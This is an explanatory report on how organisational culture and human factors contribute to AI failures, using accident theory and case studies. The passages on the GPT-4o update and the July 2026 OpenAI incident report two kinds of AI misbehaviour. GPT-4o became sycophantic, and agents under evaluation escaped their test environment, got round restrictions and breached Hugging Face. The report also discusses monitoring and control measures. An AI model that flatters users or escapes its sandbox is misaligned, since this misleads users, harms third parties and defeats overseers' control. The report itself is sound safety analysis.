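# Organisational culture and human factors as causes of AI failures, and the case for considering risk early

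## How organisations contribute to technical failures

An AI failure has organisational causes when decisions, incentives or working conditions in the company or agency behind the system made the failure more likely. These causes exist alongside technical ones, such as a biased dataset or a software fault, and often explain them. For example, a failure caused by a biased dataset can also be traced to how people chose and checked the dataset. Research on organisational causes began before modern AI. From the 1970s onwards, sociologists, psychologists and engineers studied explosions, air crashes and reactor accidents, and often found that people inside the organisation had known of the danger, or could have known, long before anyone was hurt.

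Researchers have since applied this work to AI. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that the safety of an AI system depends on the people, incentives and approval processes around a model as well as on the model itself. AUC is a common measure of predictive performance, and a high score does not make a system safe. They also dismiss worries about hypothetical future AI, but their organisational argument does not depend on that claim.

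One example is a machine-learning model used in the United States to allocate extra care to high-risk patients. Its developers used past health-care costs as a proxy for how ill a patient was. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of proxy had introduced it.

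### Hazard, risk, harm and human factors

Harm is damage to people or to things they value. In the health-care case, the harm was that sick patients missed out on care. A hazard is a state of a system, or of the organisation running it, that can lead to harm. In this case, the hazard was a model in daily use whose scores tracked spending when its users needed them to track illness. A risk is a possible harm, considered with its likelihood and severity.

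Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines a hazard more strictly, as a state that will lead to an accident if it coincides with the worst outside conditions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI and explains that this definition is practical because designers rarely control everything that contributes to an accident, but can often keep the system out of the hazardous state. For example, a team may be unable to change American health-care spending, but it can refuse to use that spending as a measure of illness.

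Human factors are the abilities, limits and working conditions of people that affect how a system performs. The term covers much more than mistakes. At Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear plant where a reactor exploded in April 1986, the computer that calculated an important safety margin was about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. At low power, an operator might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. "Operator error" is a poor explanation for failures under those conditions.

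### The risk-management cycle

Organisations that manage risk formally tend to follow a similar repeating process. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, describes a general version in ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018). ISO defines risk more broadly than safety engineers do, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes unexpected benefits. The objectives are the organisation's own, so the process covers harm to outsiders only if someone chooses to include it. However, ISO does ask organisations to consult the people whom a decision affects.

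Managers first decide how much risk, and of what kind, they will accept. Five steps follow, and every one of them depends on people.

1. Identify. Staff describe what could go wrong and why. They can list only what they are able to imagine and willing to write down, and ISO tells them to consider the "biases, assumptions and beliefs of those involved". The health-care developers went wrong at this step.
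2. Analyse. Staff estimate likelihood and consequences, and judge how well existing safeguards work. Experts disagree, especially about rare and severe events, which ISO concedes are hard to quantify. It wants analysts to document the disagreements and assumptions and pass them to whoever decides. A single number in a summary slide loses them.
3. Evaluate. Someone compares the estimate with the limits that managers set at the start. The result can be to do nothing further, to study the risk more, or to reconsider the objectives. Much depends on whether the limits survive a deadline.
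4. Treat. The options include dropping the activity, removing the source of the risk, making the harm less likely or less severe, buying insurance, and knowingly accepting what remains. Someone needs the budget and the authority to choose. ISO warns that a treatment may not work as intended and may bring new risks.
5. Monitor. Staff check whether the treatment works and whether circumstances have changed. This requires people who will report bad news and a person whose job is to act on it.

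In practice, teams go back and forth between the steps. One of ISO's principles is that human behaviour and culture influence every stage. But the standard is guidance, which ISO says organisations cannot use for certification, and a company can complete all five steps on paper while learning very little.

### Missed warnings and latent conditions

Organisations with procedures like these still have accidents, and the British sociologist Barry Turner gave one of the first explanations. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined the public inquiries into three disasters and found that each had taken years to develop. During this time, which he called the incubation period, events accumulate that contradict what the organisation believes about its hazards. People overlook or misread these events until some incident sets off the disaster.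 This happens because managers hold rigid beliefs or dismiss complaints from outsiders, and sometimes because a "decoy" problem draws attention away from a larger one. Turner called the whole pattern a failure of foresight.

On this account, one person's mistake is rarely enough to cause a disaster. The person also needs time and the resources of a large organisation, which helps unwittingly. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on this work, also quotes a warning against judging decision-makers harshly in hindsight. The evidence has a related weakness, because inquiries look only at systems that failed, as another sociologist, Charles Perrow, later observed. Ignored complaints and outdated rules may be just as common in organisations that never have a disaster, and inquiry reports alone cannot show whether they are.

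The psychologist James Reason shifted the emphasis from unseen warnings to weak defences. Reason (2000) contrasts a "person approach", which blames individuals for inattention or moral weakness, with a "system approach", which examines their working conditions and builds defences against their errors. An accident combines active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, with latent conditions, the weaknesses that earlier decisions created and that stay harmless until other events expose them. Reason pictures the defences as a row of slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. Latent conditions usually last longer than active failures and are present before an accident happens, so people can find and repair them in time.

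Kroll and colleagues object that the Swiss cheese picture treats failures as random. At the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak in 1984 became the worst industrial accident in history, the same pressures weakened several safeguards at once. Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), describes how cost-cutting and political pressure led the owners to eliminate refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduce the workforce. The objection applies more to the picture than to the idea behind it, because Reason traces latent conditions to the decisions of designers and managers, which are hardly random.

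### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Turner and Reason both allow that accidents can be prevented, but Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems no amount of good management will prevent every accident. His argument, which Downer explains clearly in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), applies to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. A system is complex, in Perrow's sense, if its many parts interact in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see. It is tightly coupled if one event leads to the next quickly and automatically, with little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because trouble in the sociology department does not spread to physics. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple.

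Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves in the cooling system. Backup valves happened to be shut, and a tag hanging from a switch covered the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve malfunctioned while its indicator showed the wrong position. Each fault was trivial and of a kind that plant operators deal with every day. A system with millions of parts has so many possible combinations of trivial faults that a disastrous one will eventually occur, and nobody can predict which. Perrow called these accidents "normal" in the sense of inevitable rather than common, and the only way to prevent them completely is not to build such systems.

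A group of researchers centred on Berkeley instead studied organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations and reported that they shared agreement at all levels that safety and performance both matter, a culture of reliability, heavy use of backups, and close study of accidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). Reason also admired these organisations for their constant preoccupation with the possibility of failure.

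The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Perrow held that most disasters have organisational causes and that normal accidents are a minority, among which he did not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Downer reports that few critics deny the logic of Perrow's argument when pressed. They dispute how many accidents it covers and whether it is useful.

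Two of the reliability researchers, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, made a concession, perhaps unintentionally, when they wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that technology this well understood is not complex in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control is not tightly coupled either, because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. The space shuttle, by contrast, had just over 4,000 critical components and more than 3,000 waivers, which allowed it to fly with unresolved problems.

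The textbook page *Organizational Risks*, from the AI Safety Book, suggests that AI developers copy high-reliability organisations, for instance by preparing for surprises. These habits may well help, but a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) works with a technology that changes quickly and that nobody fully understands, and it has products to sell. In both respects it resembles the shuttle programme more than a carrier in peacetime, so the carriers' safety record is weak evidence of what the same habits would achieve at an AI developer. Air traffic control may offer the more useful lesson that coupling is partly a design choice. For example, an AI tool that drafts payments for a clerk to approve, rather than sending them itself, leaves time to catch an error.

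### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic about preventing accidents through engineering. Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and was right that backups add complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But engineers can also simplify a design, loosen its coupling or replace a dangerous material with a harmless one.

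Leveson's own account starts with accidents in which no component broke. The European rocket Ariane 5 and the spacecraft Mars Polar Lander were both lost because of how their components interacted, although every component met its specification. Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators, so testing one part cannot establish it. In her view, preventing accidents requires setting limits on what the system may do and making sure that someone or something enforces them. The health-care model fits this account well because a model can predict costs accurately and still misdirect care.

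The systems view also changes how investigators think about causes. In 1995 an airliner crashed near Cali in Colombia after a pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer to select a beacon called Rozo. The computer matched "R" to a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations, including pilot error, a chart that did not match the computer's database, poor training, and the lack of an international standard. Each fully accounts for the sequence of events. The choice of root cause depends on where investigators stop asking why the accident happened, and they will stop early if they are looking for a person to blame.

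This breadth can make it hard to prioritise. Perrow complained that a diagram based on Turner's work, once enlarged into a general blueprint, showed everything as connected and equally important. A systems analysis can have the same flaw, but a manager with a fixed budget still has to decide what to repair first.

### Safety culture and safety climate

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coined the term "safety culture" in their first report on Chernobyl, in 1986. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals which ensure that nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention they deserve. It consists of the framework that management provides and the way staff at all levels respond to it. Good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. The advisers expected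 every reader to protest, "But this is what we do already", so they added a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves.

The IAEA defines safety culture as an ideal, which an organisation either meets or does not. Other definitions are neutral. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, finds no universal definition and quotes several, including "the way we do things around here", which describes something every organisation has, whether good or bad. A more useful definition for studying failures falls between these two and treats safety culture as the shared norms and practices that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals.

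Safety climate is what staff say in surveys about how their workplace treats safety. Researchers use it as a measurable proxy for culture, though how well it reflects culture is disputed. Staff can sincerely report that safety comes first at their company when that priority has never been tested by the need to delay a product.

Safety culture can also become a circular explanation if investigators infer a bad culture from the accident and then cite that culture as the cause. To avoid this, they need evidence that predates the accident, and there was plenty of it at Chernobyl.

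### Three meanings of "early"

In 1986 the IAEA's advisers accepted the Soviet account of the Chernobyl accident, which put almost all the blame on the operators. By 1992 they had learned that some of the actions reported as violations had not broken any rule. They still thought the operators had acted badly, but they gave much more weight to what had happened years before the accident.

Considering risk early can mean considering it before designers commit to a design. Control rods should slow a reactor down, but at Chernobyl a graphite section hung below the absorbing part of each rod, with water beneath it. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the chain reaction there. This could make matters worse in an emergency shutdown, and the IAEA's advisers thought it had probably contributed decisively to the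 explosion.

"Early" can also mean before release, when the design largely exists and someone must approve, restrict or refuse it. The Soviet authorities approved this type of reactor even though it failed many of the country's own design requirements.

The third meaning of "early" is before an accident, while weak signals are appearing. A reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's had an accident at Leningrad in 1975, and another at Chernobyl had a fuel failure in 1982. In 1983 the fault in the control rods came to light at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, but nobody corrected it. The operating staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused the Leningrad accident.

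For an AI developer, the equivalents are choosing what a model should predict, deciding to deploy it, and handling complaints and near misses afterwards. Different people with different powers make these decisions, so evidence that one kind of early attention to risk works does not show that another kind does.

Even an organisation that is careful at all three points can miss something. In 1988 a large section of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Laboratory tests and decades of experience had led engineers to believe that cracks in the fuselage would grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them, but many tiny cracks along a row of rivets could join up suddenly. Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", one that results from a well-founded belief that turns out to be false, and expects such accidents to be more common in highly innovative technologies. Engineers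 also learn something new from epistemic accidents, which they rarely do from normal accidents. If Downer is right, developers of a technology as new as AI will discover some of its hazards only once it is in use, and early attention in the third sense matters more for them than in a mature industry.

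## What investigations of AI failures found about the organisations involved

Few AI failures have led to an investigation detailed enough to show what went on inside the organisation. The five discussed here involve a test car, a driverless taxi, a government benefits office, a chatbot, and a group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). The investigators ranged from an independent federal agency to the company responsible, which affects how far to trust each account. In four of the five cases, someone had noticed at least part of the danger beforehand, so most were not epistemic accidents in Downer's sense.

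| Case | Technical trigger | Organisational condition | Who had seen the risk | Who could have acted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | Software did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks, and held back emergency braking | No safety division or formal safety plan; one operator per car instead of two | Trainers, who prepared operators for such pedestrians | Managers who approved road tests and switched off the car's own automatic braking | New safety department; second operator and automatic braking restored |
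| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | Car mistook a frontal impact for a side impact and pulled over with a pedestrian underneath | Nobody in charge of informing regulators | Nobody, as far as the published reviews show; over 100 staff knew the facts by the next morning | Executives, lawyers and government-affairs staff | California suspended the permit; most senior leaders left |
| Dutch childcare benefits, 2013 onwards | Model used nationality to help select claims for checking | Harsh repayment rules; staff not told why a claim scored highly | A legal adviser in the benefits office | Senior officials, ministers, parliament and judges | Government resigned; compensation scheme |
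| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Training on user ratings made the model flatter people | Favourable user tests outweighed testers' doubts | Some expert testers, in part | Staff who approved the release | Update withdrawn; behaviour problems can block a release |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents under evaluation got out of their test environment | No monitoring of these evaluations; poor escalation of early signs | An internal team, in late May | That team, and leaders handling a related incident on 5 July | Compulsory monitoring; rules on who can stop and restart a run |

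### Uber's test car in Arizona

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not represent a pedestrian who intended to cross away from a crosswalk.

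Uber's software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then delayed braking for one second in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The software still did not make an emergency stop after the delay, because Uber allowed one only to prevent a crash, not to make it less severe.

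Uber knew that people crossed roads in this way. Its operators encountered them routinely and trained with motorised dummy pedestrians. The company had therefore prepared its staff for crossings that its software could not anticipate, on a route that its test cars had driven about 50,000 times.

Uber had also removed two safeguards. Volvo's own system could warn a driver and brake for pedestrians, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the crew of each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, even though they had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed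 this operator's recordings.

The Uber division that ran the tests employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no manager responsible only for safety and no formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also criticised Arizona's oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

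Uber stopped road tests for nine months, then resumed them on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, with two people in each car and Volvo's braking system switched on. It hired safety specialists, made their department independent of the developers, and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

### Cruise's collision and what it told regulators

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped briefly, and then moved forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Engineers at the consultancy Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her. It moved again because its software wrongly classified the frontal impact as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact. The taxi could have stayed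 where it was because it was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map prevented the software from detecting this.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report together with an analysis by Exponent. Before the company briefed officials on 3 October, more than 100 employees knew that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. Staff planned to rely on a 45-second video to inform the officials. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud.

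Cruise's executives were focused on news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. The chief legal officer went into briefings without knowing about the dragging. A paralegal was mainly responsible for written reports to the federal regulator, and the first two reports omitted the dragging. Cruise's leaders disbanded the crisis team less than 24 hours after the accident. California suspended the company's permit on 24 October, and General Motors then replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024).

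These failures made the aftermath worse, but they cannot have caused the dragging, which was over before any of the meetings. It is unknown whether other organisational failures helped to cause it. Quinn Emanuel's remit excluded the safety of Cruise's vehicles and its safety processes, and Exponent's excluded the company's safety systems and culture. Neither review examined how Cruise came to put cars with this weakness on the road, although there were earlier incidents to examine. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said that Cruise had expanded to San Francisco without training its cars enough on articulated buses.

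### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score claims for childcare benefit, and staff manually checked the highest-scoring claims. One of the model's inputs was whether a claimant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who checked a claim were not told why it had scored highly.

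The model's scores did so much damage because the authority treated small errors, such as a missing signature, as grounds for demanding a whole year's benefit back. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report on what happened, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Politicians had demanded a tough approach after an earlier fraud scandal, and the highest administrative court upheld the repayment rule until 2019.

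In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits office, wrote a memo saying that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020. The government resigned in January 2021 and set up a compensation scheme.

Many of the families came under suspicion because investigators were pursuing their childcare agency, regardless of how the model had scored them. The common account of the case, which blames a racist algorithm, is therefore only partly right.

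### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It told users what they wanted to hear, even when this meant endorsing their anger or encouraging rash decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that its engineers had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

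Before the release, the model did well in automated tests, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they mostly worried about its tone and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company's release checks did not include a test for it. Staff therefore had only the testers' vague unease to weigh against the favourable results, and they went ahead with the release. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

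The favourable trial was weaker evidence than it looked. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a flattering model will do well in a trial that measures whether users like it. OpenAI had used much the same measure to train the model and to check it. Afterwards, the company said it would treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the numbers looked good.

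### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The 2025 reforms were little help because they covered decisions to release models, and these agents were still in internal testing.

Most of what is known about the organisation's role comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team had seen an agent get round its restrictions in late May. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, but the leaders who handled it did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen. They dealt with the immediate security faults, and evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)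 reports that the company missed or did not act on several warning signs.

OpenAI also had protections that it did not use. It monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It left out safeguards that apply to its public products because it wanted to find out what the models could do, which is a reasonable motive for loosening restrictions on them but a much weaker one for not monitoring them.

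Nobody at OpenAI realised what had happened for about a week. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that it was responsible for the attack.

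OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It has also clarified when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused some training, and at the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold. Safety experts had told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's own policy may have required it to pause development of the models involved.

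OpenAI later split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build its systems. This change is harder to judge. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* offers the favourable reading that people can file warnings with a central team and forget them, and that analysts work better close to the engineers. After the Tempe crash, Uber did the opposite and moved safety staff away from the developers. Working close to developers probably helps safety staff notice problems but makes it harder for them to insist on a delay.

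### Six unlearned lessons

Kroll and colleagues list six organisational weaknesses that recur in disasters and that they believe AI developers have failed to learn from.

1. Poor risk perception. Organisations imagine too few ways to fail, or scatter what they know among separate teams. Before the 2008 financial crisis, new financial products also made it easier to hide risk.
2. Incentives. Growth and speed bring rewards, and staff carry out safety procedures for their own sake. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX, although the version in the MAX differed in important ways.
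3. Permanent rush. Managers recover lost time by cutting into safety margins. The US Navy dropped safety-critical work from an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to get it back into service, and later lost it in an accident.
4. No bad news. Staff hide problems, or managers reject what they hear. When a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could hurt it, the bank changed the assumptions in its model. It collapsed about two and a half years later.
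5. Safe components do not make a safe system. Parts that each work as intended can combine to cause harm, as Leveson also argues.
6. Kicking the can. Designers leave difficult decisions to operators or users, who then take the blame. If a hospital tells a nurse to check a chatbot's advice, the nurse may be held responsible for a dangerous prescription that the chatbot suggested.

The five AI cases support the first lesson best. Uber did not plan for bored operators, OpenAI did not test for sycophancy, and in 2026 its leaders did not understand what their staff had observed. Incentives also appear in several cases. Uber could run more cars with smaller crews, Dutch officials were under political pressure to catch fraudsters, and GPT-4o's training rewarded it for pleasing people. OpenAI said little about incentives in its account of the July incident, either because they mattered less or because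 companies are reluctant to discuss them.

There is much less evidence of permanent rush. The published accounts do not tie any of the five failures to a particular deadline. Cruise's staff were in a hurry on the night of the accident, but that was an emergency. Rush may still have played a part without appearing in the accounts, because investigators can reconstruct a car's braking from its data more easily than they can establish what it was like to work in an office.

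"No bad news" covers several different problems. In the Netherlands, managers received a clear warning and ignored it. OpenAI's decision-makers heard the testers' doubts about GPT-4o and gave them too little weight. In 2026, an observation did not reach the people who needed it, and at Cruise the bad news reached more than 100 employees but not regulators. Encouraging staff to speak up might have helped in the 2026 case, but it would have done little in the others, where people had already spoken.

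The fifth lesson fits Uber, whose car depended on the operator in an emergency while the operator relied on the car. It also fits the Dutch case, because officials combined a seemingly fairly harmless model, which only selected files for checking, with a rule that turned small mistakes into huge debts. It partly fits Cruise. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed, but the car's map was wrong. The sixth lesson fits Uber, whose operator was charged with negligent homicide, and the Dutch parents, but neither of the OpenAI cases.

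Some of this agreement is to be expected. The six categories overlap, since pressure to release a product counts as both an incentive and a form of rush, and most large organisations would show signs of two or three of them. Kroll and colleagues also chose their disasters to illustrate the lessons, so these cases don't test them.

### When an organisational condition counts as a cause

A common way to decide whether a condition caused an accident is to ask whether the harm would still have happened if that condition had been different and everything else had been as similar as possible. This counterfactual test needs a specific alternative. Investigators can work out what would have happened if Uber had left Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on, but not what would have happened if Uber had had "a better safety culture".

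An organisational explanation therefore has to show that the culture led to a decision, that the decision left the system in a hazardous state, and that this state led to harm. In Uber's case, the evidence for the last step is excellent. Volvo's simulations suggested that its standard braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Researchers in Britain restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. The NTSB also calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

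There is no comparable evidence for the first link, the NTSB's inference that Uber accepted so much risk because it lacked safety staff and plans. The inference is plausible, especially as Uber restored automatic braking and the second operator after examining its safety culture. But a fatal crash had also just halted its testing, which would have changed the priorities of almost any company, so the effect of the new safety staff cannot be separated from the effect of the crash.

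It can be unclear whether even a specific alternative would have prevented an accident. Uber's second crew member had mainly used a laptop to record events, and might not have seen the pedestrian either. But the operator probably would not have watched television with a colleague in the next seat.

Several conditions can pass the counterfactual test. Working brakes, an attentive operator or better software might each have saved the pedestrian, so the test cannot show which of them was the real cause. This is why Kroll and colleagues say that some accidents have no single root cause. When the NTSB called the operator's inattention the "probable cause" and Uber's failings "contributing" factors, it was judging their importance, which the test does not measure.

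The answer also depends on which harm is in question. If Dutch officials had removed nationality from their model, they would have discriminated less, but the repayment rule would still have ruined many of the families they selected. If Cruise had told regulators everything on 3 October, the pedestrian's injuries would have been the same, but the company might have kept its permit.

### Hindsight

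People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people an account of a historical episode and telling some of them how it had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than those who were not.

OpenAI published two versions of the same admission on the same day in August 2026. Its technical report, which Forlini quotes, says that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post says "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI admits that its staff fell short of a reasonable standard, not only that they could have responded faster. To judge which wording is right, we would need to know how many similar oddities OpenAI's researchers saw that spring and how many turned out to be harmless. Likewise,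 if testers often feel that an update is slightly off and the update usually proves to be fine, the decision to release the GPT-4o update was more understandable than it now looks.

Hindsight can also bias counterfactual tests. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, from September 2018, and found that the car would have braked in time. But by then its engineers knew which failure to prevent. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But its investigators had already used their knowledge of the incident to improve the monitor's detection of such behaviour, and an earlier version might have missed it. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and staff had already failed to escalate what they saw in May.

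Evidence from before the accident helps avoid both hindsight bias and circular explanations. Uber had trained operators to watch for people crossing in the wrong place, and it had previously put two people in each car, as other companies still did. Criticism of Uber on these points therefore does not depend on knowing that someone would die.

### Famous failures without a comparison group

Perrow objected that disaster inquiries look only at systems that failed, and the same objection applies to AI cases. If companies without a serious accident discourage bad news just as often, then discouraging it does not help predict which companies will fail. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX to AI developers in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They acknowledge that they chose these cases for their thorough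 records, and that the cases show how organisations drift towards failure, "not how often they end in failure".

The engineer Dan Luu similarly argues that the conduct Quinn Emanuel criticised at Cruise is normal in technology companies, and was probably more open than at most large ones. If so, Cruise's culture cannot explain why the company had this crisis when other technology companies did not.

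A common condition can still be a cause, so Luu's point does not excuse Cruise. Habits that do little damage at a company that makes photo-sharing software can be dangerous at one that operates driverless cars. Luu's point does suggest that replacing one company's managers may achieve less than changing what the whole industry regards as normal.

Openness also affects which failures become well known. OpenAI accounts for two of the five cases partly because it published detailed explanations of what went wrong. A company that withdrew a faulty model without comment would not appear in a comparison like this one, so its record would look better.

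### Companies that investigate themselves

The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law prevents people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This gives companies less reason to be guarded with its investigators. Quinn Emanuel, by contrast, was investigating its own clients. It interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, but it did not interview the regulators who said Cruise had misled them.

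The report Cruise commissioned is severe about the company's leadership. Findings that embarrass the client are fairly credible, although most of the senior leaders had left by the time the report appeared, so the new management had little to lose from criticism of their predecessors. The conclusion that nobody set out to deceive regulators calls for more caution because it favours Cruise. There is evidence for it, since Cruise sent the full video to the federal regulator on the day of the briefings and discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police and fire departments. But two senior employees were apparently relieved that California's regulator had not noticed the dragging.

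No one outside OpenAI checked its account of GPT-4o. For the July incident, the company told Fortune (2026) that it was working with external advisers under the oversight of its own Safety and Security Committee. It also invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts and access to staff. METR called this an excellent precedent. But Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the observation in May, the response on 5 July and the discovery on 19 and 20 July, the events that matter most for judging the organisation. OpenAI's report also omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

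Barkett and colleagues propose an independent body for AI, modelled on the NTSB, that would publish its findings in full. It would avoid the conflict of interest but would still need the company's help. Even the NTSB relied on Uber to simulate how the revised software would have behaved, and outsiders would find it harder still to examine a frontier AI developer's models and internal records on their own.

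## What is gained by considering risk at the design stage

An investigation begins only after a failure, which may be years after the decisions that led to it. Many safety specialists argue that organisations should look for risks much earlier, while a system is still a drawing or specification and easy to change. Researchers have tested this argument mainly in construction, chemical engineering and conventional software, and the results support some versions of it much better than others.

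### Why influence over safety falls

Advocates often illustrate the argument with the time-safety influence curve, a graph Szymberski proposed for construction projects in 1997. The horizontal axis is the project's schedule, and the vertical axis is how much people can still influence safety. The line starts high, while designers are settling the basic concept, and drops steeply through detailed design and purchasing. It is low and nearly flat by the time construction starts. The curve is theoretical. Its vertical axis has no units, and for years people cited it with little evidence for its shape.

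The hierarchy of controls helps explain the decline. It ranks safety measures from the most effective, removing the hazard, to the least effective, protecting the exposed person.

| Level | What the measure does | Example for work on a roof |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard | Put the ventilation units on the ground, so that nobody climbs up to service them |
| Substitution | Replaces the source of the hazard with something less hazardous | Fix the roofing with a cold adhesive instead of a gas torch |
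| Engineering | Physically separates people from the hazard | Make the wall around the roof high enough to act as a guardrail |
| Administrative | Changes how people work | Train the crew and limit who may go near the edge |
| Personal protective equipment | Protects the exposed person | Issue harnesses |

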